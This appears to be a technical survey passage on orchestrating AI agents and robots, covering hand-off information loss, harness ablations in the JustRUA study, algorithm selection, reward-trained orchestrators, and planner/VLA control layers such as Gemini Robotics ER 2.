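A result can pass every check and still leave out something the next system needs. For example, a perception system might describe a pharmacy counter as "two paper bags next to a card reader". That description fits a scene where both bags stand free, but also one where the card reader's cable runs through a bag's handle, so lifting that bag would pull the reader off the counter. Let $f$ be the function that turns a scene $x$ into a message. If $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$, a receiver that has only the message cannot respond differently to the two scenes, however intelligent it is. If the scenes need different grasps, the receiver will sometimes choose the wrong one.

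Depth estimation shows how much information can be lost when one system summarizes its output for another. A depth map gives a distance for every pixel, so an image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 distances. A specialist that reduces them all to "near" or "far" passes on a single bit. If two bags are both near, the other system can't tell from that bit which one is in front. A depth map in which every distance is 30 centimetres too long can be more useful than the correct label, because the error doesn't change the order of the bags.

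Some loss of information is desirable, since the car needs an address and not a recording of the phone call. The designer has to keep whatever would change the receiver's next action, which is hard to predict for an agent that handles unfamiliar tasks. It helps to let the orchestrator ask follow-up questions, such as whether anything is touching the left-hand bag, and to send the original along with the summary. Model Context Protocol (MCP) results can include images, audio and links to files. MCP's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) describes a plan for new releases every six months. In November 2026, MCP's maintainers published a draft extension for large files, under which the model would handle only a file's details, such as its type and size, while the file went straight to its destination. A depth map could then reach a grasping system without anyone describing it in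 words.

Some recent designs bring back the shared workspace for the same reason. *One Supervisor, Many Modalities* (Saini and Bishwas, 2026) describes a system that stores the user's request, attachments and intermediate results in one state object that every component can read, and claims that this eliminates information loss during hand-offs. The state object preserves whatever earlier components wrote down, but it can't recover the cable if the perception system never recorded it.

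### JustRUA: the same model with a different harness

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these choices matter by changing the harness while keeping the model, GPT-6 Astra, fixed. The model directly controlled a simulated two-armed robot. At each decision, it received images from three cameras and the measured positions of the arms, and it returned a target position for one or both grippers. Conventional planning software, rather than a learned policy, then computed the movements.

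The tests came from RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks, such as stacking bowls or putting tubes in a rack. Full success on a task scores 100, and many tasks give partial credit. The official evaluation takes 2,100 episodes, which is too many to repeat for every design, so Wang and colleagues used 111. They ran the 23 tasks with the most variable results on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above it.

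| Harness | Score | Empty grasps | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 29.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Full history | 34.7 | not reported | $3.76 |
| Motions cut to 20 control steps | 38.0 | 47 | $4.94 |
| Grip readings | 39.8 | 41 | $5.51 |
| Predicted depth | 42.4 | 16 | $7.74 |
| Coordinates solved in code, no limit on decisions | 50.3 | 15 | $12.53 |

In an empty grasp, the gripper closes on an object but fails to hold it. The counts and costs come from 42 of the episodes, one for each task.

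**Full history.** The official harness kept only the images from the last two observations. When the researchers kept all the images, the model could still use the position of an object that the arm had since blocked from view. They made this change while moving the agent into Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. The move alone did not help, so they credit the gain to both changes together.

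The planning software occasionally produced an unstable path that swept an arm across the table, and the model received no new image until the movement ended. The new harness stopped every motion after 20 control steps, or about 0.8 seconds. It also reported to the model how many of the planned steps had run, which showed whether the motion was complete. The score on precision tasks rose from 9.4 to 25.0.

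The official interface reported the gripper opening that the model had requested, which doesn't show whether the gripper is holding anything. In one episode the model requested an opening of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new readings showed that the fingers had stopped at 0.44 and were pressing on something with about 25 newtons on each side, so the tube was in the gripper. The format of the readings also mattered. With full JSON, which took 3,100 characters per decision, the number of empty grasps stayed at 47, and the record became so long that Codex had to compress it in 38% of the episodes. With a compact version of 1,800 characters, Codex didn't have to compress the record, and there were 41 empty grasps.

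Depth Pro, a specialist that estimates distances from a single ordinary image, supplied a depth image for each camera. The researchers told the model that these were estimates and were least reliable around thin objects and edges. If a prediction failed, the harness marked it as unavailable.

**Coordinates in code.** Finally, the model could write and run code, which it used almost entirely for geometry. To find a tube on the table, it took a pixel, worked out the direction $\mathbf{d}$ in which the camera at position $\mathbf{p}$ would see it, and calculated where that ray meets the table at height $z_t$:

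$$\mathbf{q} = \mathbf{p} + \frac{z_t - p_z}{d_z}\,\mathbf{d}$$

In that episode, the next command sent the gripper to within 1.2 millimetres of the tube's calculated axis. For points above the table, the model could combine the rays from two cameras. On the same layout, the agent scored 40 with predicted depth alone and 100 with code.

The last step also removed the limit of 100 decisions per episode, so better coordinates may not account for all of its 7.9-point gain. An earlier experiment suggests that the limit mattered. When the model could send up to four moves per decision, the score rose from 38.0 to 42.0, and most of that gain came from six episodes that had previously run out of decisions.

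The cost per episode more than tripled between the second row and the last. The harness resends the whole history at every decision, so each extra image or reading adds to the cost of every later decision. The figures are lower bounds because they apply the lower price to all repeated input.

Changing the form of the requests did not help. When the model specified movements relative to the gripper's current position, the score fell from 38.0 to 33.9 and the arms hit objects 20 times instead of 7, probably because all the other coordinates were relative to the room, so each move needed an extra subtraction. Named operations such as "pick" and "handover" scored 34.6.

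### Why depth helped and grasp hints did not

The depth estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres, yet they reduced empty grasps about as much as exact depth from the simulator did (16 and 17). The estimates mostly had the order of distances right, and the researchers think this was enough for the model to position the gripper. But exact depth scored higher overall (46.0 against 42.4), so the errors may have mattered elsewhere.

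Wang and colleagues also tried giving the model affordances, which are the ways an object allows a robot to act on it. Another specialist proposed up to eight grasps for each object, and software calculated which surfaces each arm could reach. When the harness drew these hints over the camera images and added predicted depth, the score was 30.9. The best version put the hints in a separate panel and scored 42.1. That is about the same as depth alone, even though the hints show where to put the gripper and so seem closer than a depth map to what the model needs. This version also had 34 empty grasps, compared with 16 for depth alone.

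The researchers explain the result by when each kind of information is useful. Grasp hints matter only when the robot is about to grasp, and reach matters most when one arm has to pass an object to the other, which was rare. But the hints took up space and cost money at every decision. Depth, by contrast, is relevant to almost every movement.

The way the hints were presented may also have hurt the results. Two of the four versions replaced the clean camera images with marked ones, a third showed each camera view three times, and the panel shrank the depth images. The experiment is good evidence against adding hints to every observation in these ways, but not against the hints themselves. The grasp specialist could instead be a tool that the model calls when it is ready to pick something up.

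### What a single path of tests can show

The total gain of 20.6 points is strong evidence that the harness matters, and Wang and colleagues cite a similar finding from Anthropic about Claude models on robotics tasks. The contribution of each step is much less certain, because they ran each configuration only once and estimate that the score on the 111 episodes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Grip readings added 1.8 points and predicted depth added 2.6, so either gain could be due to chance. All configurations used the same layouts, though, which should make comparisons somewhat more reliable. The fall from 41 to 16 empty grasps, which another AI model counted from videos and logs, is better evidence that depth helped.

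The order of the tests also matters, because the researchers tested each design on top of the ones they had already kept. If $s(K)$ is the score with a set $K$ of changes, they measured the value of a new change $d$ as $s(K \cup \{d\}) - s(K)$ for only one $K$. Five changes can form 32 combinations, and the path from the official harness to the final one covers six. Grip readings might be worth more or less once the model has depth. A design that failed early, such as the named operations, might work better with accurate coordinates. Testing all 32 combinations would take 3,552 episodes, more than the official evaluation they were trying to avoid. All the results also come from one model in one simulator.

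Even with the final harness, 21 of the 42 tasks scored below 50 in the first round of episodes. The most common cause was a plan that didn't suit the arm. In one task, the robot has to flip a tile and add it to a row, which a single arm can't do. The model's input didn't describe that limit, and the model never passed the tile to the other arm. In a separate experiment, the researchers first showed the model a successful episode. It then passed the tile correctly but knocked over the row with the final push and scored 0.

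## How an agent picks the right system for a task

A tool call can match its schema exactly and still go to the wrong tool. Suppose the robot at the pharmacy counter has two grasping policies, A and B. Its developers trained A mostly on boxes and B mostly on soft paper bags. Both policies accept the same request and return the same kind of result, so the orchestrator can't tell from the format which one to call.

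### Rice's selection problem

John Rice gave this problem a general form in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1976). His formulation has a set of tasks and a set of algorithms. A performance measure $p(a, x)$ gives the result of running algorithm $a$ on task $x$, such as whether it succeeded or how long it took. Each task has features $f(x)$, which are facts one can observe before running any algorithm. A selector $S$ maps those features to an algorithm, and the aim is to find the selector with the best average value of $p(S(f(x)), x)$.

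The *best single system* is the algorithm with the highest average performance across all tasks. The *perfect selector* always picks the algorithm that does best on the kind of task at hand. A real selector is worth having only if it beats the best single system.

Suppose boxes and bags are equally common, and the two policies have these success rates:

| | Boxes | Bags | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
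| Policy A for everything | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Policy B for everything | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Perfect selector | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The best single system is A, and perfect selection would add 15 points. Now take a selector that picks the better policy with probability $q$, for boxes and bags alike. Its average success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.9q + 0.4(1-q)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.8q + 0.5(1-q)\big] = 0.45 + 0.4q,$$

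which is above 0.70 only if $q$ is above 0.625. A selector that is right 60% of the time beats a coin toss, but the robot would do better to ignore it and always use A.

That threshold assumes that the selector makes mistakes equally often on boxes and bags. Always using A means choosing the better policy for every box and the worse one for every bag. This is correct only half the time but still gets 70%, because a wrong choice loses 50 points on a box and only 30 on a bag. Developers who report only how often their selector picks the better policy therefore haven't shown that it helps.

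The two policies could together achieve more than 85%. If they fail independently, at least one of them would succeed on 94% of boxes and 90% of bags, or 92% overall. A selector that can only distinguish boxes from bags can't reach 92%, because it would have to predict which particular bags B will fail on. An agent that notices a failure and tries the other policy could achieve part of the improvement, as long as the first attempt didn't tear the bag.

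Selection worked early on for logic problems. A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and searches for a way to make it true, and solvers that are fast on some formulas can be extremely slow on others. SATzilla, a system from the 2000s, measured features of a formula that were quick to compute, such as the number of variables and clauses, and used them to predict how long each of several solvers would take. It then ran the one with the shortest predicted time, and it won several medals at the 2007 SAT Competition. The selector was a statistical model with no general intelligence, which supports the premise that matching tasks to systems doesn't require any. But the conditions were unusually good. All the solvers took the same kind of input, and the developers could test every solver on a large collection of past formulas, whereas nobody has a comparable record of pharmacy errands.

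### Whether a skill would work now

SATzilla picks before anything has happened. A robot has to pick again after every step, and which skill is best depends on where the robot is standing. SayCan, a system that Google researchers published in 2022, dealt with this by multiplying two estimates. For an instruction $i$ and the robot's current situation $s$, it picks the skill

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \; p(k \text{ is useful} \mid i)\; p(k \text{ succeeds} \mid s).$$

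A language model calculates how probable a skill's description is as the next step of a plan. A value function, trained on the outcomes of earlier attempts, estimates from the camera image whether the skill would succeed.

Suppose a resident asks for the tablets while the robot is in the hallway. The language model might give "pick up the tablets" 0.6 for usefulness and "go to the bathroom" 0.3. But no tablets are in view, so the value function gives picking them up a 0.05 chance of success, compared with 0.9 for going to the bathroom. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the bathroom. Once it gets there, the value function gives picking up the tablets a higher chance of success, and picking them up then has the higher product.

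Multiplying the two estimates makes sense if they are independent, because the product is then the probability that the skill both helps and works. Multiplying also means a very low value for either estimate can rule a skill out. However, the rule covers only one step at a time, needs a trained value function for every skill on the list, and doesn't determine when to interrupt a skill that is already running.

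Most later orchestrators have no equivalent of the second estimate. They read a description of what each tool can generally do and have to infer whether it would work now. The simulated home robot described earlier had a yes-or-no version of the estimate, since it could pick up an object only if the object was close and the robot had a free hand. SayCan's estimate could also fall in between, such as a 30% chance of success.

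### Training an orchestrator by reward

SayCan's two estimates came from separately trained models, and nobody trained the combination on whether whole tasks succeeded. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained the orchestrator on whole-task success. They started from Qwen3-8B, a small language model with 8 billion parameters. The orchestrator could call web search, a code interpreter, models for mathematics and programming, and several general models, including GPT-5. Another language model wrote the tool descriptions for these models after seeing how each had done on ten sample tasks.

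During training, the orchestrator attempts each task several times, and every attempt gets a reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} \sum_j w_j\, \tilde m_j & \text{if the attempt solved the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The measurements $m_j$ are whether the attempt solved the task, how much money it cost, how long it took, and how many times it called each tool. Money and time count as negative numbers. The tilde means that the training software rescales each measurement so that the lowest value among the attempts becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weights $w_j$, also between 0 and 1, represent what a user cares about. A user who wants privacy, for instance, could put a high weight on searching local files instead of the web.

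Suppose a user gives success a weight of 1, money 0.5 and time 0.25, and has no preference among tools. One attempt solves the task for 4 cents in 3 minutes. Another solves it for 20 cents in 5 minutes, and a third costs 10 cents and fails after 4 minutes. The rewards are 1.75, 1 and 0. The software subtracts their average, 0.92, and divides by their standard deviation, 0.72, which gives 1.16, 0.12 and −1.28. Training then makes the choices in the cheap success more likely and those in the failure less likely, while the expensive success has little effect. To keep the orchestrator from learning to default to one tool, Su and colleagues also changed the available tools and their prices from task to task.

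This reward doesn't handle unfamiliar tasks well, because every failed attempt gets 0, whether the orchestrator gives up at once or spends a lot of money first. Su and colleagues also removed any generated task that language models couldn't solve in eight tries. The orchestrator therefore had little reason to learn to report that no tool is suitable, which is the right answer when the robot encounters its first child-resistant cap.

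They tested the result on three sets of text tasks. Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult questions from many academic subjects, FRAMES tests factual reasoning, and τ²-Bench tests an agent in conversations where it must call functions to help a user. In the table, cost and time are averages over the first two tests.

| Orchestrator | Tools | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Minutes |
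|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic tools and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic tools and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Basic tools and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Basic tools and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

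GPT-5's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell by 14 points when it could call other models, because it sent most of its calls to GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model. Before training, Qwen3-8B relied too heavily on GPT-5, which made it nearly as expensive as GPT-5 alone. After training, it spread its calls more evenly. On τ²-Bench, it called GPT-5 in about 40% of steps, used cheaper models or tools for the rest, and still scored higher than GPT-5 alone.

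The cost saving is the most convincing result. The two-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam is small and covers only the questions without images. On τ²-Bench, the trained orchestrator scored 80.2, which is above the 77.7 Su and colleagues got when they tried to reproduce GPT-5's result, but below the 84.2 OpenAI had reported. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may delegate better.

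### Where the ability comes from

The last four rows of that table come close to the experiment proposed earlier for testing whether a selector must be generally intelligent, since the specialists stay the same and only the selector changes. The models' success as selectors didn't track their general ability. GPT-5, the strongest of these models without tools, was the worst orchestrator. Qwen3-8B scored only 3.2% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but its trained version scored 37.1% by directing other systems. This fits Drexler's observation that a manager can send a problem to the chemists without being able to solve it.

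But much of the general ability came from the tools. When Su and colleagues replaced the models with others that the orchestrator hadn't used in training, including Claude Opus 4.1 but not GPT-5, its score on the same exam fell to 22.0. Every other orchestrator they tried with those tools scored lower, so what it had learned about selecting carried over. The experiment suggests that a selector can be much weaker than the systems it selects from. It doesn't show that a collection without any general model would do as well, and even the 8-billion-parameter selector is a small general model.

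*Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (Ghosh, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller selector, built from a lightweight network and a text encoder. It chose among ten language models after reading the first 30 tokens (short pieces of text) that each produced. On a programming test, it solved 87.1% of problems with an average of 1.44 calls, while a fixed team of five roles solved 85.9% with five calls. This is some evidence that a narrow selector can be enough, though only for choosing among models of similar size on familiar text benchmarks.

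Ghosh and colleagues mainly studied which models the selector depended on. They measured how often it picked each model and how much a small change in the numbers representing a model's output would change its decision. The two measures often gave different results, so some of the most popular models had little influence on the selector's decision and some rarely chosen ones had a lot. A model with more influence on that decision isn't necessarily more likely to be right. Still, a developer who wants to remove a seldom-used specialist should first test the agent without it, because call counts alone don't show how the selector's other choices will change.

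If an errand succeeds after 30 choices, it is also hard to tell which of them helped, because the reward comes at the end. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator by going back to a decision, keeping everything before it fixed, and trying a different choice. They compared the costs of the alternatives directly, since all started from the same point. When scoring success, they also took account of the number of tries. A choice that led to one success in one try scored 0.83, while four successes in four tries scored 0.996. A plain average would have given both a score of 1.

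One orchestrator could send work to a cheap, weak model or an expensive, strong one, and it learned to choose between them differently depending on the task. During training, the cheap model's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a mathematics test and fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Without the reward for low cost, performance fell only slightly, but token use rose by between 24% and 82%. Rewarding only success does not discourage unnecessary calls to the expensive model.

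### Before and after training

Letting a model delegate can make it less accurate if it hasn't been trained to do so. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let the model Qwen3.5-27B either answer a question directly or write a short program that divided the work among copies of itself. The 688 text-only questions covered mathematics, science and facts that take several searches to find. The model got 71.5% right when it answered everything alone, but only 65.1% when it could choose to delegate. After training, it got 87.9% right and still answered nearly half of the questions without delegating.

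Li and colleagues used supervised training rather than rewards to teach the orchestrator to imitate a stronger model's examples of how to divide up a question. They first used 2,257 examples that had led to correct answers, then 712 that had also passed a check for poor coordination, such as a program that failed to pass on a result or gave the verifier the expected answer. They did not train the copies that did the delegated work.

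The rise from 71.5% to 87.9% overstates the benefit of delegation, because only the runs with delegation could search the web. Search matters most for HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that supplied 200 of the 688. Without those questions, the untrained model scored 81.4% alone and 70.1% when it could delegate, while the trained model scored 87.7% alone and 89.3% when it could delegate. Most of the improvement over the original model on the remaining questions therefore appeared even without delegation. Training clearly fixed the drop in scores that delegation had caused, but there is weaker evidence that delegation then improved them much.

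*MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of choosing between different systems. Its orchestrator, Maestro, answered questions about images, including charts, medical scans and geometric figures. Maestro has 4 billion parameters and could call five other models, such as one for charts and one for medicine. Each call specified a model, a skill and a question, so Maestro had to learn which combinations worked. It received 1 point for a correct final answer and lost 1 point for breaking the required format.

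Before training, Maestro averaged 52.7% over ten sets of questions, slightly below the 54.7% that the same small model got by answering directly. After training it averaged 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for GPT-5. About half of the improvement came from two of the ten sets. Its score on geometry rose from 38.9% to 77.4%, and its score on fine details in large images rose from 41.4% to 88.0%. The small model alone had already scored 77.0% on the image set, so much of that gain only recovered accuracy that Maestro had lost before training.

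Without access to the other models, the trained system's average score fell by 12.1 points and its geometry score fell to 22.3%. Removing the penalty for bad formatting from training lowered the average by 13.1 points. Without that penalty, many selection failures would have been malformed requests, which the typed calls described earlier are meant to prevent.

An orchestrator also has to decide what to give the system it picks. In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), every delegation specifies an instruction, the relevant context, a set of tools and a model. The orchestrator can only delegate work or finish. Training it to imitate expert examples raised its success on GAIA, a test of research and tool use on a computer, by 11.5 percentage points. In a separate experiment, Ruan and colleagues left the model unchanged and had another model repeatedly rewrite its instructions after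 reviewing results and costs. This raised success by 3 points and cut the average cost by 18.5%.

None of these trained orchestrators directed a physical robot, and the training methods would be hard to use on one. Su et al. and Wu et al. both compared several attempts at the same task. Returning to an earlier decision requires restoring the exact situation, which is easy with a text record but hard after a robot has torn a bag. Training in simulation would avoid this problem, but it would help only if the simulated grasping policies failed in the same situations as the real ones.

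### Choosing every call in advance

An orchestrator that picks the next system after each result has to run a large model many times. It could instead write the whole plan at the start, with branches for different results, and let ordinary software carry it out. For the errand, the plan might be to phone the pharmacy, drive to the address if the order goes through, and otherwise phone the next pharmacy on the list.

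*AGENTORCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 650 business procedures in simulated office software, with 64 tools available for each. Each procedure had several variants with different inputs and errors, for a total of 3,220 variants. The measure averages two scores, one for how closely the agent's calls match those of a reference solution and one for whether they had the right effects, such as creating a record only once.

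Choosing step by step was more accurate than planning in advance for every model, but the gap has shrunk. It was 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5, the last two with extended reasoning. Model size doesn't explain the smaller gap by itself, because larger models within the same family didn't consistently have smaller gaps. In a comparison of three models, choosing step by step took on average 23 times as many model calls per procedure as planning in advance, partly because a plan can be reused for every variant of the procedure.

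Liu, Huang and colleagues also improved the advance plans in three ways. When a model built its plan piece by piece, with software checking that each piece was valid, accuracy rose by 10 points on average. Letting the model revise a plan after seeing how it ran added about 6 points, including on variants that it hadn't used for the revision. Training on 3,000 other procedures added 12 points.

The 8.5-point gap reflects more than the value of feedback, because the step-by-step agent also saw the actual inputs before its first choice, while the planner had only the general description. But the test also favoured planning. The researchers obtained the correct behaviour by running the reference solution on every variant, so an author had already provided for every outcome in the test. Choosing again after each result probably helps more on an errand in an unfamiliar town, where nobody has provided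 for every outcome in advance.

### Long lists of tools

Adding tools to an agent lets it do more but also gives it more ways to choose wrongly. Suppose each unsuitable tool has a 0.1% chance of looking better than the right one, independently of the others. With $n$ tools, the agent then picks correctly with probability $0.999^{\,n-1}$, which is 99% for 10 tools, 91% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. In practice, the chance of confusion varies from tool to tool. An agent won't choose a car when it needs a label reader, but it will often confuse two grasping policies with similar descriptions, so the number of near-duplicates matters more than the total number of tools.

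Recent experiments show both effects. Wu and colleagues found that Maestro's average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 66.5% as they increased its skills from two to eight, because each new skill covered a kind of question that the earlier ones handled badly. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested much smaller changes, adding either a third model to a pool of two or another attribute to each model's description. Their own orchestrator improved in both cases, but MasRouter, an earlier trained selector, lost between 7.8 and 9.0 points. Changing even a very short list can therefore make it harder to use, depending on how the selector was trained.

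Long lists also cause practical problems. Strehlow, Küster and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that OpenAI's models accept at most 128 tools. Their own system cuts off the rest of the list, so the agent can't use any specialist past the 128th. Longer lists add more text to the model's input, which they say makes its output worse.

Strehlow and colleagues split the choice of tools into two stages. One model saw only the names of 15 groups and their tools, and assigned parts of the task to groups. Other models then chose from the full descriptions within each group. With 102 tools and the older model GPT-4o mini, this used 18% fewer tokens than giving one model the whole list, but it took two to three times as long and the answers were worse. Another language model rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The two-stage system averaged 4.16 when the task needed one tool and 3.71 when it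 needed several, compared with 4.68 and 4.20 for the single list. It also made many unnecessary calls. Strehlow and colleagues warn that it can have trouble when groups have similar abilities or when a task requires a lot of exchange between groups.

Because they used the same 102 tools throughout, their results don't show how quickly accuracy falls as a list grows. The comparison with Maestro doesn't show this either, since its added skills were useful for the test questions. To measure it directly, researchers could keep the tasks and the suitable tools fixed, add unsuitable tools in steps from ten to a thousand, and vary how closely these resemble the right tool. If accuracy fell mainly when the added tools resembled the right one, better descriptions would help more than shorter lists.

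## A slow planner directing a fast robot controller

The orchestrator has to keep directing a specialist after choosing it. A grasping policy takes several seconds to lift a paper bag, and in that time the handle can tear, the robot's fingers can slip, or the pharmacist can point out that it's the wrong bag.

Many recent robots split control between two layers. A slow planner, usually a general model, acts as the orchestrator and decides on the next step. A fast controller, usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), produces the movements for that step. The planner has to judge from the outside whether the controller is succeeding, and most of the difficulties with this design come from that judgement.

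### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind announced its version of the design in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three models. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that controls humanoids and two-armed robots. Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") is the planner, which talks to people, breaks a request into steps and tracks progress. On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself and can typically adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

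ER 2 calls the VLA like any other tool. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare a VLA or a navigation program as a tool, then stream video, sound or text to ER 2. At the pharmacy counter, ER 2 might ask the pharmacist which bag is Ana Novak's, then send the VLA the instruction "pick up the left-hand bag". It would monitor the video while the VLA moved the arm, and send the next instruction once the bag had left the counter.

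Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, describe such systems as two nested loops. In the outer loop, the planner reads the task and the record so far and chooses an instruction $l$. In the inner loop, the VLA repeatedly draws a movement from its policy,

$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid o_t, l),$$

using the latest observation $o_t$ and the same instruction each time. The inner loop ends when a termination condition $\beta(o_t, t)$ becomes true, and the planner chooses again.

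Google tested ER 2 with a VLA on real robots, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person operating the robot by remote control. The human operator helps to locate failures because a skilled operator makes few motor errors, so if the robot still fails, the cause is probably the planner's instructions. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three settings, and Parada says that it can manage sequences of several minutes with hundreds of decisions, but these are the company's own results. Sequences of that length would cover the pharmacy counter but not the whole errand.

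### Why the planner can't do the moving

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) estimates that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. A language model that answers without extended reasoning produces 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which is between 200 and 400 times too slow.

If the paper bag slips out of the gripper one metre above the floor, it lands after $\sqrt{2 \times 1 / 9.8} \approx 0.45$ seconds. A controller that sends 83 commands a second can adjust the fingers 37 times before then, but the language model needs at least 2.5 seconds for its first response. Reasoning adds to the delay, and with high reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn.

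A faster language model would solve only part of the problem, because the robot also needs the skill of coordinating its joints. In *direct control*, a general model issues the robot's movement commands itself, with no learned policy in between. When Berman and colleagues tested this on legged robots, they paused the simulator while the model produced each command, so slow answers wouldn't affect the results. The models still struggled, and none got the humanoid to stand up from the floor, even by writing a control program.

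A learned controller supplies that skill. When the same researchers gave the models a pretrained walking policy for a four-legged robot, the models only had to choose a speed and direction, and could complete simple navigation tasks. They still failed at tasks that required tracking the robot's position for a long time.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) adds two parts to the planner and the VLA. Below the VLA, a real-time layer keeps the robot balanced and enforces its joint limits. An event monitor, which could be a small video model or a set of rules, runs alongside the other parts and watches for events that need an immediate response. If a customer steps in front of the robot, the monitor stops the movement at once and alerts the planner. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 can also halt a humanoid when a person comes near and resume work once the area is clear. But a stop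 that depends on the planner can't be faster than the planner, so the event monitor is still useful.

Interrupting a movement also takes care. If the pharmacist says "not that one" as the fingers close, the planner can request a stop, but the arm may still be moving when the next instruction arrives. Grid Robotics recommends that the harness confirm the movement has ended and the body is in a suitable position before sending a conflicting command.

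Gemini's streaming connection lets ER 2 plan the next step while the VLA carries out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to pause between steps. The planner's information can still be out of date. If an answer takes three seconds and the robot is walking at half a metre per second, the robot will have moved 1.5 metres by the time the answer arrives.

### Knowing when a step is finished

An instruction like "pick up the bag" has no fixed duration. If the planner moves on to the next instruction too early, the robot leaves the counter empty-handed. If it moves on too late, the robot wastes time or disturbs work it had already done correctly.

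Hansen and Xu describe knowing when a task is done as one of the hardest challenges in robotics, and they report two measurements of it. In the first, ER 2 assigns each frame of a video to one of five levels of progress, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right level 57.4% of the time. Random guessing would score 20%, and Google says ER 2 beats competing models. The figure counts all errors equally, whether the model was off by one level or by four.

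The other measurement is how accurately the model finds the moment when an event occurs, such as when to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 achieved 91.3% accuracy and was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. A delay of that length does no harm when the robot is leaving the counter, but it matters when the robot is filling a glass so that a resident can take a tablet. If the tap delivers 100 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 96 millilitres, nearly half a small glass.

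Hu and colleagues compared three ways to end a step, mostly on simulated tabletop tasks:

- A timer returned control to the planner at regular intervals.
- A success detector returned control when the VLA seemed to have completed its instruction.
- The planner predicted how long each step would take before it began.

The success detector worked consistently well. Predicting the duration worked worst, probably because a VLA takes a different amount of time on each attempt. The detector had an unrealistic advantage because it could read the simulator's exact state. When the researchers made it less accurate, performance held up under moderate error but fell at high error rates.

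They recommend calling the planner every 4 to 8 seconds if it runs on a timer. Shorter intervals generally worked a little better but required more calls to the planner, and with very long ones the robot ran out of time on tasks with several steps. If a step is equally likely to end at any point in an interval of $H$ seconds, the robot waits $H/2$ seconds on average for its next instruction. Over 20 steps, that adds up to one minute of waiting with a 6-second timer and ten minutes with a 60-second timer.

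Checking often can stop the robot too early if the detector makes mistakes. Suppose a grasp takes ten seconds and the detector checks once a second, with a 5% chance each time of wrongly reporting success. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. Waiting for two positive reports in a row would reduce this to about 2%. But consecutive frames look alike, so a detector that is wrong once will often be wrong again, and the second check will help less than the 2% figure suggests.

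The VLA's own report isn't enough either, because the arm can finish its grasp and hold nothing, or firmly hold another customer's bag. Even after a successful grasp at the counter, the robot may no longer have the bag two streets later. Grid Robotics separates four questions: whether the robot accepted the request, whether the movement ended, whether the physical effect holds, and whether the result is what the user wanted.

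### Which layer limits the robot

Hu and colleagues also varied the models in each layer. Three Gemini 2.5 models of different sizes performed about equally well as planners when they could reason before answering. Turning reasoning off made the planner worse, especially on long tasks. The VLA's size mattered much more than the planner's, mainly because the larger VLA followed instructions better.

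A small VLA trained further on the test environment did worse than the same VLA without that training, particularly on long tasks. The researchers think the extra training made it less able to follow varied wording, which it must do when a planner gives it new instructions. A specialist can therefore get better at familiar commands while getting worse at following new ones.

These results agree with the earlier evidence that a small orchestrator can direct stronger systems. But the planners were older models and the tasks were simple. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger planners may matter more when a robot has to use something unfamiliar, such as a new coffee machine.

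### HumanCLAW: a planner with a reliable body

Since the controller has such a large effect, researchers have to remove its errors to measure the planner. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and several universities, did this for nine general models in 41 simulated houses. Each model had to find an object, walk up to it and, in about half of the 1,218 episodes, sit on it.

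For every half second of movement, the model received an image from the humanoid's camera and a short written history. It chose a basic skill, such as walking, turning or sitting, and a number for the distance, angle or height. Separate software produced the movement. The humanoid couldn't lose its balance, but walls could stop it and it could knock things over. The movement software was very reliable, with walks covering 97% of the commanded distance and turns 99% of the commanded angle.

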